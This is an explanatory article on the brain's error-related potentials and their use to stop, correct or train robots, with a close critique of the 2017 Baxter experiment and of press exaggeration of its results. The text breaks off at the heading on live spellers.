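# Using the brain's error signals to stop, correct and teach robots

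## What the brain does when it notices an error, and how a computer detects it

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs within about half a second of a person noticing an error. The error can be the person's own, such as a wrong key press, or a machine's, such as a robot arm reaching for the wrong box. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the change. Since the 2010s, several research groups have used this signal to make robots stop, switch to another action or learn a better one, without a typed or spoken command. The person does not have to produce the signal on purpose, though paying attention helps.

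The field is still small. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) searched four databases and found thirteen articles in which ErrPs helped a person and a robot work together. All the results came from laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent, so the weakest of these systems did little better than a coin toss.

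### Recording the brain from the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When one nerve cell signals to another, ions flow across the membrane of the receiving cell and produce a tiny voltage. One such voltage is too weak to measure from outside the skull, but many at once add up to a signal that an electrode can detect, typically measured in millionths of a volt (microvolts). Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the usual reasons for preferring EEG to other recording methods: it is safe, portable, fairly cheap and precise to the millisecond. It is poor at showing where in the brain a signal comes from, because each electrode picks up a blend of activity from a wide area. Electrodes also pick up voltages from blinking eyes and tense muscles.

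Part of that blend consistently follows particular events, such as a flash of light or a key press. Researchers call this part an event-related potential and describe it by its peaks: whether each is negative or positive, how long after the event it comes, and where on the head it is largest. The ErrP is an event-related potential that follows an error.

### The response to one's own errors, to feedback and to machines

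Psychologists found the signal while studying people's own mistakes. Holroyd, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex, Selection for Action, and Error Processing*, trace the current interest to a 1990 report by Falkenstein and colleagues in Dortmund, which laboratories in Illinois and Oregon soon followed up. Participants had to respond as fast as they could, so they sometimes pressed the wrong key. About 80 milliseconds after a wrong press, the voltage over the front and middle of the head reached a negative peak, now called the error-related negativity. It began to build before the press was complete. A broader positive peak, the error positivity, follows at roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds and is largest further back on the head. The negative peak can appear even when people do not report a mistake, whereas the positive one seems to depend on their being aware of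 it.

Sometimes people cannot know that they made an error until they get feedback. In a 1997 experiment that Holroyd and colleagues describe, participants estimated a length of time and then learned whether the estimate was good enough. Feedback that it was not evoked a similar negative peak, whether the feedback was a sound, a sight or a touch. This response arrives later, about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback, because the feedback is the first sign of the error.

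A person has to see and understand a robot's movement to notice its mistake, so the mistake is more like negative feedback than a slip of the person's own finger. *You Are Wrong!* (Ferrez and Millán, 2005) tested whether such mistakes evoke an ErrP at all. Three volunteers pressed a left or right key to send an imaginary robot to one side of a room, while two progress bars on a screen showed where it was going. At each step, the bar had a 20 percent chance of moving the wrong way. Wrong moves produced a negative peak about 270 milliseconds after the bar moved, a positive peak between 350 and 450 milliseconds, and another negative peak at about 550 milliseconds. One of the three volunteers did not clearly show the first peak. Ferrez and Millán named this response an interaction ErrP. Its shape was close to that of the response to one's own slips, and its timing was close to that of the response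 to feedback.

Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, use the separate term observation ErrP for the response to watching another person or a machine err. The distinction matters for robots that work on their own, because people who only monitor a device tend to have smaller ErrPs than people who steer it, according to a review by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), *Errare machinale est*. Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, showed people videos of a robot arm that either poured orange juice into a cup or spilled it, and of two other robots that managed or failed to pick up a ball. The researchers could tell success from failure from the EEG in most participants, though often with accuracy only slightly above chance.

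Much of the evidence suggests that all these responses come from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The peaks are largest over the midline of the head, but scalp measurements alone cannot establish where in the brain a voltage comes from. Holroyd and colleagues list stronger evidence. Brain scans show that the ACC is more active after errors, and a single area within it responded both to wrong key presses and to bad feedback. In monkeys, individual neurons there fire after errors and when an expected reward fails to arrive. Patients with damage to the ACC and its surroundings made about as many errors as healthy people but had no error-related negativity. The ACC does not work alone, since damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes also alters the signal, although two studies of such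 patients found conflicting effects.

### What the signal stands for

Psychologists still disagree about what the brain is registering. In the early account, error detection, the brain compares the response under way with the one the situation calls for, and a mismatch produces the signal. In the conflict account, the ACC registers competition between two responses, which requires no such comparison. Someone who answers too soon keeps taking in the stimulus, so the correct response becomes active just after the wrong one and competes with it. This account fits hasty key presses well but is harder to apply to a person watching a robot, who has no response of their own in progress.

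Holroyd and Coles (2002) proposed that the signal means "worse than expected". In their theory, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, continually predict how things will turn out. When the prediction gets worse, the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, drops, and the effect of that drop on the ACC appears on the scalp as the negative peak. The theory implies that the peak should come at the first sign that an outcome will be worse than expected, and experiments supported this. The peak followed people's wrong responses when they could learn which response was right, but followed the feedback when it was random and there was nothing to learn. The size of the peak also depends on what the alternatives are. In another experiment, a result of zero money evoked a large negative peak when the other possible results were wins, but none when they were losses.

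The main rival theory today is that the brain is responding to surprise. Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, proposed a model in which the medial prefrontal cortex responds whenever an expected event, good or bad, fails to occur. In most experiments errors are rare as well as bad, as *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out, so the two theories predict much the same data. Separating them requires a test in which the correct action is the unexpected one. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* reports such a test, in which participants watched another person perform a task. In some trials that person held a false belief that made an error the likely outcome. Among observers with strong expectations, unexpected correct responses and unexpected errors were among the events that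 evoked the largest negative peaks.

Other results favour the reward theory. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* followed the brain's response to feedback while people learned. The response to positive feedback shrank and shifted earlier, to the cue that predicted it, while the response to negative feedback hardly changed. If the signal reflected only surprise, both responses should have changed in the same way. Perhaps both findings are right, because watching someone else act is a different task from learning from one's own rewards.

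The dispute matters to anyone building a robot because, if surprise is enough, a robot that does the right thing in an unexpected way may evoke an ErrP, and one that makes a familiar mistake for the tenth time may evoke only a weak one. Most experiments cannot separate error from surprise, because their designers make the robot err at random in only 20 to 35 percent of trials, so its errors are also unexpected. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe two experiments with error rates of 40 and 50 percent, in which the ErrP persisted at a lower amplitude, and they conclude that rarity alone cannot explain it. However, a person who has just pressed the left key may still expect a move to the left however often the machine gets it wrong, so these experiments are stronger evidence against rarity as the full explanation than against surprise. The later positive peak is no more specific to errors, since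 *Right but Still Lousy* (2025) found it after correct responses that had an unfavourable outcome.

### Why one trial looks so different from a hundred

The tidy curves in articles about ErrPs are averages. Poole and Lee, for example, illustrate the signal with an average over 185 trials from one person. Averaging works because the response to the error comes at about the same time in each trial, while the rest of the EEG rises and falls without regard to it. Write a single recording as

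recording = response + background

and let the background vary with a typical size σ. In an average over N trials the response stays as it was, and the background shrinks to about σ/√N. Suppose the response is 4 microvolts high and the background typically 10. In a single trial the background swamps the response. Over a hundred trials it falls to about 1 microvolt, and the peak stands out.

In Ferrez and Millán's plots, the voltage range shrinks as more trials are averaged. Averages over a whole session fit on a scale of plus or minus 4 microvolts. Averages over one short series, with perhaps a dozen errors, needed a scale of 10, and single trials needed a scale of 20. Two series recorded six minutes apart from the same person also looked noticeably different. Averaging can also distort the shape of the signal. If the peak comes a little earlier in some trials and later in others, the average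 shows a low, broad hump that doesn't appear in any single trial.

A robot must respond before the same mistake has been repeated a hundred times, so the computer has to detect the brain's error response from one event, without averaging. This is called single-trial detection. To compensate for the missing repetitions, the computer uses what it learned beforehand about the shape of the response.

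### From half a second of EEG to a yes or a no

The program that makes this decision is called the decoder. The first step is calibration, which fits the decoder to a new user with examples recorded from that person. The user watches a machine make correct moves and staged errors, and the experimenters know which moves were errors, so they can label each stretch of EEG. Ferrez and Millán's decoder is a useful example because most later ones take similar steps.

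The computer first cuts out a window of time. In the moving-bar experiment, this ran from 150 to 650 milliseconds after the bar moved, which includes the expected peaks and leaves out the first moments, when the person is only beginning to see the movement. To place the window, the computer must know when the movement happened. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020), in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, call this a weakness of most ErrP decoders, because outside the laboratory the computer isn't told when a possible error occurs.

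To filter the signals, Ferrez and Millán first subtracted the average of all 32 electrodes from each one at every instant, which removes activity common to the whole head. They then kept only oscillations between 1 and 10 cycles per second, because the ErrP is a slow wave and much of the interference from muscles and mains electricity is faster.

The remaining signal must be reduced to a short list of numbers, called features. The researchers kept two electrodes on the midline, one at the top of the head and one nearer the forehead, and reduced the recording to 128 readings a second. Half a second of each trial gave 64 readings per electrode, or 128 voltages in total.

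A classifier then compares this list with what it learned in calibration. Ferrez and Millán's stored a few typical patterns, usually two to four, for "error" and as many for "correct". A new trial gets a score for each class, which is higher the closer the trial lies to that class's patterns, and the two scores become a probability:

P(error) = score for error / (score for error + score for correct)

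Many other groups use linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. Chavarriaga and colleagues found that no method was clearly better than the others. Reported accuracies were often between 70 and 80 percent whichever method a group used. With so few participants in each study, differences between people probably affected accuracy more than differences between methods did.

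The last step is to compare the estimated probability of an error with a threshold. Ferrez and Millán's decoder reported an error when this probability exceeded one half, but other thresholds are possible. A lower threshold detects more errors but also produces more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe a decoder's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of real errors that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions that it flags as errors. Averaged over three participants, Ferrez and Millán's decoder recognised 79.9 percent of the errors and 82.4 percent of the correct moves, which makes a false alarm rate of 17.6 percent. In 1,000 moves of which 200 are wrong, a decoder with these rates would flag about 160 of the errors and miss about 40. It would also flag about 141 of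 the 800 correct moves.

| | Decoder reports an error | Decoder reports no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move was wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Move was right | 141 | 659 | 800 |

The detection rate is 160 out of 200 and the false alarm rate is 141 out of 800. Overall accuracy, the share of all moves that the decoder judged correctly, is 819 out of 1,000, or about 82 percent. A decoder that never reported an error would score 80 percent, so accuracy is a poor measure when errors are uncommon. A good detection rate also does not make an alarm trustworthy, since only 160 of the 301 alarms in the table, a little over half, follow a real error.

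Since both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a score that covers all thresholds. They plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and measure the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is also the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct action. A high AUC means the decoder separates errors from correct actions well, but someone still has to choose a threshold before a robot can act on the decoder's output.

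### From psychology to machines

It took about a decade to go from explaining the signal to using it. In *EEG-based communication*, Schalk, Wolpaw and colleagues (2000) worked with people who had learned to move a cursor by changing the strength of their own brain rhythms. Their system was a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands, and like all such systems it made mistakes. When the cursor selected the wrong target, an error potential followed. The researchers saw this potential in averages over many trials, so they could not yet use it to correct individual mistakes.

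Parra, Spence and colleagues (2003), in *Response error correction*, then corrected human mistakes in real time. Seven people had to choose quickly between two answers about what they saw. When the computer detected an error-related negativity after a key press, it switched to the other answer, which had to be right if the first was wrong. Errors fell by about 21 percent on average, but the spread across people was as large as the average, and two of the seven did not benefit.

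Ferrez and Millán's experiment included the machine's mistakes, but they decoded the recordings afterwards, so the decoding didn't change what the imaginary robot did. They calculated how their decoder would affect a brain-computer interface that interpreted its user correctly 80 percent of the time. If an ErrP cancelled the command, about 70 of every 100 commands would go through, and about 94 percent of those would be right. If an ErrP reversed the command, from left to right or right to left, every command would go through, but only about 82 percent would be right, because each false alarm would turn a good command into a bad one. For the participant with the weakest detection, reversing commands would have been worse than using no decoder.

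Three years later, Ferrez and Millán tested the method live in *Simultaneous Real-Time Detection of Motor Imagery and Error-Related Potentials* (2008). Two people steered a cursor by imagining movements, and the cursor went back a step whenever the computer detected an ErrP. This was a closed loop, in which the decoded signal changes the machine's behaviour while the person watches the result. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that wrong commands fell from about 30 percent to less than 9 percent. The test had only two participants, but the method had now worked in live use as well as in a calculation.

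### Override and reward

Sending the cursor back a step is an override, which interrupts or changes the robot's current action without changing its program. The robot may stop, undo the movement or switch to an alternative, but it is as likely as before to go wrong the next time it meets the same situation. An override also has to rely on a single reading of the EEG. If the decoder misses the error, the wrong action goes ahead, and a false alarm interrupts a correct action.

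The other use is to change the program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and tries to increase that reward over time. A detected ErrP can serve as a negative reward, for example −1, and its absence as 0. With the rates in the table, the reward would average −0.8 for a wrong action and about −0.18 for a right one. A single trial provides little information, but after twenty tries of each, the wrong action would have received around sixteen penalties and the right one three or four. A decoder too unreliable for a good override may therefore still be useful for training the program.

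Chavarriaga and Millán first tested the idea with six people who watched a cursor move along a line, and an offline analysis showed that the device could learn the best behaviour from an imperfect decoder. Iturrate and colleagues later tested it live with two people and a simulated robot, which learned to reach the place each person had in mind in 92 percent of cases for one and 75 percent for the other. Learning this way takes repetition, and the robot keeps making mistakes in the meantime while the person watches. When there are more than two options, the robot also has to find the right action by trial, because an ErrP indicates that the last action was wrong but not which action would have been right.

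## The Baxter experiment of 2017: switching a robot's choice with a brain signal

When a robot has only two options, an ErrP is enough to identify the right one. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes an override based on this principle. The team, from Boston University and MIT, recorded the EEG of volunteers as they watched Baxter, a humanoid robot made by Rethink Robotics, reach for one of two objects. If the decoder detected an ErrP, the arm switched to the other object before completing its reach.

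Most earlier brain-controlled robots required users to imagine particular movements or watch flashing lights, which takes training or constant attention. A keyboard or mouse is easier, but the researchers argue on MIT CSAIL's project page, *Brain-Controlled Robots*, that using one briefly distracts people from the task. They also wanted to help paralysed people. Salazar Gómez (2017) includes the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Error-related potentials for adaptive decoding and volitional control*, and looks for simpler ways to help people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but can still think and feel.

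Iturrate and colleagues had already used ErrPs with a real robot arm in 2015, as Welke and colleagues recount. The arm learned to reach a target that the person had in mind, using decoded ErrPs as the reward. In the Baxter experiment, each ErrP took effect immediately, and the robot learned nothing from it.

### One trial from start to finish

The volunteer sat half a metre from Baxter, behind curtains that hid the rest of the laboratory, and looked at a point just below the robot's arm. Each side had a target with its own light. Both lights flashed to get the volunteer's attention, and then one marked the correct target.

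Baxter then picked a target at random, with a 70 percent chance of picking the right one in the closed-loop sessions. The program that ran the experiment had chosen the right target and made Baxter miss it in some trials on purpose. According to *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), most earlier studies likewise showed the observer which action was correct. Researchers therefore know exactly which trials contain an error, but the experiment tested only how well a computer can read the signal, not whether a person can spot mistakes that the robot's own software would miss.

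The arm moved in two stages, starting with a sideways movement towards one target that showed the volunteer what Baxter had picked. As the arm lifted off the table, it released a push-button switch on its underside, which marked time zero for the decoder. The researchers wired the switch straight into the EEG equipment because a software message would have been less precise.

The computer collected 800 milliseconds of EEG from that moment, took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it, and sent a single bit to the robot. A 0 kept the arm on its original target, and a 1 switched it to the other. A 1 also changed the face on Baxter's screen from neutral to embarrassed. The arm then reached forward to finish the trial, which could have four outcomes.

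| First movement | Bit from the decoder | Where the arm ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the right target | 0 (no ErrP) | Right target |
| Towards the right target | 1 (false alarm) | Wrong target |
| Towards the wrong target | 1 (ErrP detected) | Right target |
| Towards the wrong target | 0 (missed ErrP) | Wrong target |

In this task, the arm reaches the right target if and only if the decoder classifies the first movement correctly, so the robot's success rate equals the decoder's accuracy.

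### How the decoder reached its answer

The cap had 48 electrodes, and the equipment took 256 readings a second from each. In 800 milliseconds that came to about 205 readings per electrode, or nearly 10,000 in total, which the computer had to reduce to one bit.

It first filtered the signals to keep oscillations between 1 and 80 cycles per second, a much wider range than the 1 to 10 that Ferrez and Millán had used. It then subtracted the average signal across all the electrodes from each electrode's signal. Finally, it kept only nine electrodes, in a three-by-three grid over the top of the head, where the ErrP is strongest and blinks and muscle activity interfere less.

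The computer calculated 199 features from these nine signals. They measure, in different ways, whether the new trial looks more like a typical error or a typical correct movement. The computer calculated what was typical by averaging all the training trials with errors and, separately, all those without.

The first 190 features come from covariances. A covariance is a number that shows how strongly two signals rise and fall together. A method called xDAWN combined the nine electrodes into five weighted mixtures, chosen to make the brain's response stand out from the background. Applying it to the two averages gave ten reference curves, five for errors and five for correct movements. The computer put these alongside the nine signals from the new trial, which made 19 curves, and calculated the covariance of every pair, counting each curve paired with itself:

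19 × 20 / 2 = 190

A further mathematical step, a tangent space projection, converted these values into a form that a simple linear classifier can use.

The other nine features, one per electrode, are easier to picture:

feature = correlation with the average error − correlation with the average correct movement

A positive value means that the trial looks more like an error at that electrode.

Like linear discriminant analysis, the classifier scored each trial with a weighted sum of its features. Finding good weights was difficult because the first training block had only 50 trials, far fewer than the 199 weights. With so few examples, many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, including sets that have merely memorised its noise. The researchers used an elastic net, a form of linear regression that discourages this by penalising large weights. It looks for the weights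 w that minimise

prediction error + a × (sum of |w|) + b × (sum of w²)

where a and b set the strength of the two penalties. The penalty on absolute values pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and the penalty on squares keeps any single feature from dominating. In the researchers' settings, nearly all of the penalty was on the squares.

The last step was to choose the threshold above which a score counted as an ErrP. The researchers chose the one that gave the lowest cost on the training data:

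cost = √(0.7 × (1 − detection rate)² + 0.3 × (false alarm rate)²)

Suppose one threshold detects 80 percent of errors with a false alarm rate of 40 percent, and a stricter one detects 60 percent with a false alarm rate of 20 percent. The costs are

√(0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.28

√(0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.35

so the formula favours the more lenient threshold. If both weights were 0.5, the two thresholds would tie. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues put more weight on detection because a missed error could injure someone or interrupt a factory process. That makes sense for an emergency stop, where a false alarm costs only a little time. In the Baxter task, a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, since either one sends the arm to the wrong target.

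### The volunteers and the sessions

Twelve people took part, recruited through advertisements at the two universities. Only one had used an EEG system before. The researchers did not train them or select those with strong ErrPs, as some studies of brain-computer interfaces do, so the results better show how the method would work for a newcomer. A session lasted about an hour and a half, including the time to fit the cap, and was divided into nine-minute blocks of 50 trials.

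Seven of the twelve participants only watched. Their sessions were open-loop: the EEG had no effect on the robot, and they knew this. Baxter reached for its target in a single movement. In seven of the eight open-loop sessions, it was right half the time. The researchers used these recordings to choose the decoder's settings, such as the frequency range and the number of electrodes.

The other five people each completed a closed-loop session of four blocks. The first block was for calibration, with no decoder running, and the program chose at random whether to signal to Baxter that it had made an error. The computer then trained a decoder on those 50 trials, of which only about 15 would have begun with a wrong movement. From the second block on, the decoder controlled the arm, and the computer retrained the decoder after each block on the data gathered so far.

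The researchers excluded the data from one of the five participants, who was in a meditative state during the task. The live results therefore come from four right-handed men, with at most 150 live trials each.

### What was live and what came afterwards

The ErrP appeared as expected. In an example from a closed-loop session, the average difference between the brain signals for wrong and correct movements had a negative peak about 250 milliseconds after the arm began to move, and then a positive peak. The response was strongest over the middle of the head.

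Detecting the error signal in single trials was much harder. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues report accuracies only for offline analyses. For the live sessions, they chart the AUC and the detection and false alarm rates. They report that the decoder did worse live than offline, which they expected because a live decoder can learn only from earlier blocks. Even offline, with all of a person's trials available, the AUC for the closed-loop sessions was only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Welke and colleagues, who had no part in the experiment, described the live performance as "around chance level".

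The offline accuracies came from cross-validation. The computer divided the recordings into ten parts, trained the decoder on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. To estimate chance accuracy, the researchers repeated the analysis with the labels "error" and "correct" shuffled at random among the trials.

| Offline analysis | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Points above chance |
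|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction, closed loop | 64.17 | 56.49 | 7.68 |
| First reaction, open loop | 65.06 | 58.91 | 6.15 |
| Secondary ErrP, all cases | 73.99 | 58.16 | 15.83 |
| Secondary ErrP after a missed error | 83.49 | 73.19 | 10.30 |
| Secondary ErrP after a false alarm | 86.51 | 58.41 | 28.10 |

Chance is above 50 percent in the closed-loop sessions because Baxter was right more often than wrong. If Baxter was right in 70 percent of trials, someone who guessed "correct" at random in 70 percent of them would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. The chance level for the open-loop sessions is harder to explain, since nearly all of them had equal numbers of right and wrong choices, and guessing should have scored about 50 percent. Perhaps the way the researchers tuned the decoder also raised its score on shuffled labels. If so, comparing accuracy with this chance level is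 fairer than comparing it with 50 percent.

The decoder therefore picked up a little real information about the person's reaction. In the closed-loop sessions, which had only four participants, its margin over chance was under 8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.56. An accuracy of 64 percent is also lower than the 70 percent that Baxter's preset choices would have scored without correction.

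The thesis describes the approach as "technically challenging" and concludes that decoding single trials in closed loop is possible when people are engaged enough in the task and feel that they control the outcome. This is a reasonable summary of the offline results, but the live results support it less strongly.

### The second reaction, when the correction goes wrong

When the decoder made a mistake, the volunteer saw Baxter either turn away from the right target or keep moving towards the wrong one. Both outcomes evoked another ErrP, which the researchers call a secondary ErrP. They included random signals in the calibration block to provoke secondary ErrPs, so that they would have examples from the start.

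The secondary ErrP was about twice as large as the first on average, and its shape varied less from person to person. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly because they are actively involved and expect the robot to obey them. This fits the general finding that people who control a machine have larger ErrPs than people who only monitor it. Part of the response may also have a simpler cause, which is the arm's abrupt change of direction after a false alarm.

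The larger signal was easier to decode. Accuracy was highest, at 86.51 percent, for false alarms, where the arm left the right target. Accuracy for missed errors was 83.49 percent, but this was only about 10 points better than chance. Chance was high because missed errors were rare, so a decoder that seldom reported one would usually be right. With both kinds of mistake together, accuracy was 73.99 percent.

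All these figures come from offline analysis. During the experiment, a secondary ErrP had no effect on the arm, so it could not correct a wrong choice. Using the signal live would also require a new way to time it, because the switch under the arm marks only the start of the first movement, and the arm is already in the air when the second begins. The researchers measured the usual delay between the switch's release and the start of the second movement, and used that fixed delay to place the window.

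If a future version let a secondary ErrP change the target once more, the arm would reach the right target whenever the decoder classified the second reaction correctly, even if it had misclassified the first. At the offline rates, that would happen 74 percent of the time with one decoder for both kinds of mistake, or roughly 85 percent with a separate decoder for each. The system could choose between the two decoders based on whether the robot had just changed direction. Either figure would be a clear improvement on 64 percent if the decoder worked as well live as it did offline, which was not the case for the first reaction.

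A different machine, a speller, has used a second ErrP in real time. Cruz, Pires and Nunes (2018) describe it in *Double ErrP Detection for Automatic Error Correction in an ERP-Based BCI Speller*. People spell by attending to letters on a screen, and the system picks the letter that evokes the strongest P300, a positive peak that follows something the person is looking for. According to the notes to the researchers' data, *Error-related potentials (Primary and secondary ErrP) and P300 event related potentials*, the speller replaces the chosen letter if it detects an ErrP, and the person's reaction to the replacement then shows whether the new letter is correct.

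Nine healthy people and one with paralysis of all four limbs tried the speller. It classified the first reaction correctly in 88.4 percent of cases and the second in 84.8 percent, and automatic correction raised spelling accuracy by about 5 percent, to 89.9 percent. So a second ErrP can be useful in a live system. However, unlike with Baxter, the second ErrP was not easier to detect than the first. It is also easier to time a reaction to a letter that appears on a screen at a known instant than a reaction to a moving arm.

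### How the claims grew in the press

MIT publicised the study in March 2017, and many outlets covered it. MIT News' press release, *Brain-controlled robots*, said that the system could not yet recognise secondary ErrPs in real time. Stephanie Gil, one of the researchers, expected accuracy to rise above 90 percent once it could. No result in the paper's table is that high, even offline.

Hsu (2017), in *How to Train Your Robot with Brain Oops Signals*, kept the distinction, reporting in *Discover* that the gain from the second signal was offline and that live accuracy was below 90 percent. Other accounts did not keep it. *This robot learns by reading your mind* (2017), from MathWorks, the company whose software ran the decoder, presented 90 percent as already achieved and said that all twelve volunteers had used the live system, when seven of them had only watched. Murnane (2017), in *Robot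 Makes Mistake, Human Notices And Does Nothing, Robot Responds And Corrects*, wrote in *Forbes* that the secondary ErrP already served as a backup when the decoder missed the first. Murnane also gave accuracies of 64.88 and 78.49 percent, which are not in the paper's table, and took chance to be 50 percent, which made the results look better than they were.

The figure reported most often was 70 percent. KPBS's *Researchers Take A Step Toward Mind-Controlled Robots* (2017) reported that the system identified the brain signal and corrected the robot 70 percent of the time, and Medrano's *Welcome to the Age of Brain-Controlled Robots* gave the same figure for detecting ErrPs. In the paper's text, 70 percent is how often the researchers had Baxter choose correctly before any brain signal affected its choice. Reporters may have got the number from the researchers in interviews, but it does not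 match the accuracies in the paper.

Some of the coverage also made the system sound faster and easier to use than it was. Medrano wrote that corrections could reach the robot in 10 to 20 milliseconds, which is close to the computer's calculation time but leaves out the 800 milliseconds of recording that came first. Williams (2017), in *This Mind-Controlled Robot Corrects Its Mistakes When It Senses It's Done Wrong*, wrote that anyone could operate Baxter "instantly", but each person first had to put on the cap and sit through nine minutes of calibration. Cuthbertson (2017), in the *Newsweek* article *Mind-Controlled Robots Make Machines 'Natural Extension of Us'*, described people controlling a robot "just by thinking about it", although they could only accept or reject a choice that Baxter had already made.

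Baxter's chance of choosing correctly stayed at 70 percent however often the volunteers reacted, so several headlines were wrong to say that it was learning. Only the decoder improved with practice. Murnane noticed that the task in the study differed from the one in the publicity video. In the study, Baxter was supposed to reach for the target whose light was on. The video shows it sorting paint cans and reels of wire into boxes, which is what many reports described.

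Outside experts welcomed the study, some more cautiously than others. In the story that KPBS republished from the broadcaster WBUR, Siddhartha Srinivasa of Carnegie Mellon University called it an excellent first step towards solving a much more complicated problem, because it is often unclear whether an action is a mistake. In MIT's press release, Wolfram Burgard of the University of Freiburg said work in this area could have a "truly profound impact" on how people and robots collaborate. Later that year, Burgard co-wrote the article by Welke and colleagues that put the live results at around chance.

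## When an imperfect detector helps a robot and when it makes it worse

An override that reverses a robot's choice corrects some errors and creates others. The net effect depends on the decoder's detection rate, its false alarm rate, and how often the robot's original choice is wrong.

### The error budget of a two-choice robot

Let p be the robot's own error rate, t the decoder's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. The decoder misses a share 1 − t of the robot's errors, so p(1 − t) of all actions stay wrong. It also reverses a share f of the correct actions, which adds (1 − p)f. Together,

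errors left = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

The override helps only if this total is smaller than p:

p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f < p

(1 − p)f < pt

p > f / (t + f)

The second line means that more than half of the decoder's alarms must come from real errors.

*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) reports a live test with a robot arm in which t was 70 percent and f was 13.2 percent. The table below uses these realistic rates to show what would happen in 1,000 actions by robots of different quality. Only the rates come from that test, because its arm did not reverse its choices.

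| Robot's error rate | Errors without override | Missed errors | False alarms | Errors with override | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 92 | 182 | 69% |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 106 | 166 | 57% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 119 | 149 | 37% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 125 | 140 | 22% |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 131 | 134 | 5% |

The break-even error rate is 0.132 / (0.70 + 0.132), or about 16 percent. The detector cuts errors by more than a third for a robot that errs in 30 percent of its actions, but almost triples them for one that errs in 5 percent.

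The formula also explains why Ferrez and Millán calculated such a small gain from reversing commands in their moving-bar experiment. With their average rates, the break-even point is about 18 percent, and the interface they considered was wrong only slightly more often, 20 percent of the time.

### Why a better robot needs a better detector

As a robot improves, the decoder has fewer errors to catch and more correct actions to override by mistake. A higher detection rate cannot make up for this. Even if the decoder in the table caught every error, its false alarms would still cause about 125 wrong actions in 1,000 for the robot that errs 5 percent of the time, compared with 50 with no override.

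The false alarm rate has to fall instead. Rearranging the condition gives the highest rate that a robot can tolerate:

f < t × p / (1 − p)

If a detector catches 70 percent of errors, the limit on its false alarm rate is 30 percent for a robot that errs in 30 percent of its actions, 3.7 percent for one that errs in 5 percent, and 0.7 percent for one that errs in 1 percent. *When a brain interface should undo a command*, in the newsletter *BCI, Decoded* (2026), does the same calculation for a stronger decoder, which detects 75 percent of errors and has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. With this decoder, an interface that made 10 mistakes in 1,000 actions would make 52.

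Some decoders have low false alarm rates. *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface* reports an average detection rate of 69 percent, almost the same as in the table, but a false alarm rate of only about 2 percent. Those rates would lower the break-even point from 16 percent to about 3 percent. The researchers used the ErrPs to adapt the interface's decoder and did not reverse any choices, so the lower break-even point is calculated from their averages.

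The formula treats t and f as fixed, but in practice they may change with the robot's error rate. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* notes that earlier research strongly implies that errors must be infrequent to evoke clear ErrPs. If so, a robot's mistakes may be easier to detect when they are rare, and the table is somewhat too pessimistic in its lower rows. Clearer responses to errors would mainly raise the detection rate, though, and would reduce false alarms only if the researchers used the extra clarity to set a stricter threshold.

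### Baxter with and without the override

Chavarriaga and colleagues urged researchers to be careful about the control conditions they use to judge ErrP systems. For Baxter, the natural control is the same robot without the override, which would have been right 70 percent of the time in the closed-loop sessions. With the override, Baxter's success rate equals the decoder's accuracy. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues measured that accuracy at 64.17 percent offline, so the override would have made Baxter right less often.

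In a session of about 190 trials, Baxter would have reached the right target about 133 times without the decoder and about 122 times with the offline decoder. The paper does not make this comparison, which assumes that the analysed trials kept the 70/30 mix of right and wrong choices. The decoder performed worse live than offline, so the loss in the actual sessions was probably larger.

A decoder can therefore beat chance without helping the robot. It beats chance if it flags a higher percentage of errors than of correct actions. To help Baxter, that percentage had to be more than 2.3 times as high for errors as for correct choices, because correct choices were 2.3 times as common as wrong ones.

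The open-loop sessions show how much a detector's benefit depends on the robot's own accuracy. In nearly all of them, Baxter was right only half the time, and the decoder's offline accuracy was 65 percent. If a decoder that accurate had controlled the arm, wrong choices would have fallen from about 50 to 35 percent. Almost the same accuracy would have increased the errors of a robot that was right 70 percent of the time.

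### What happened in live spellers

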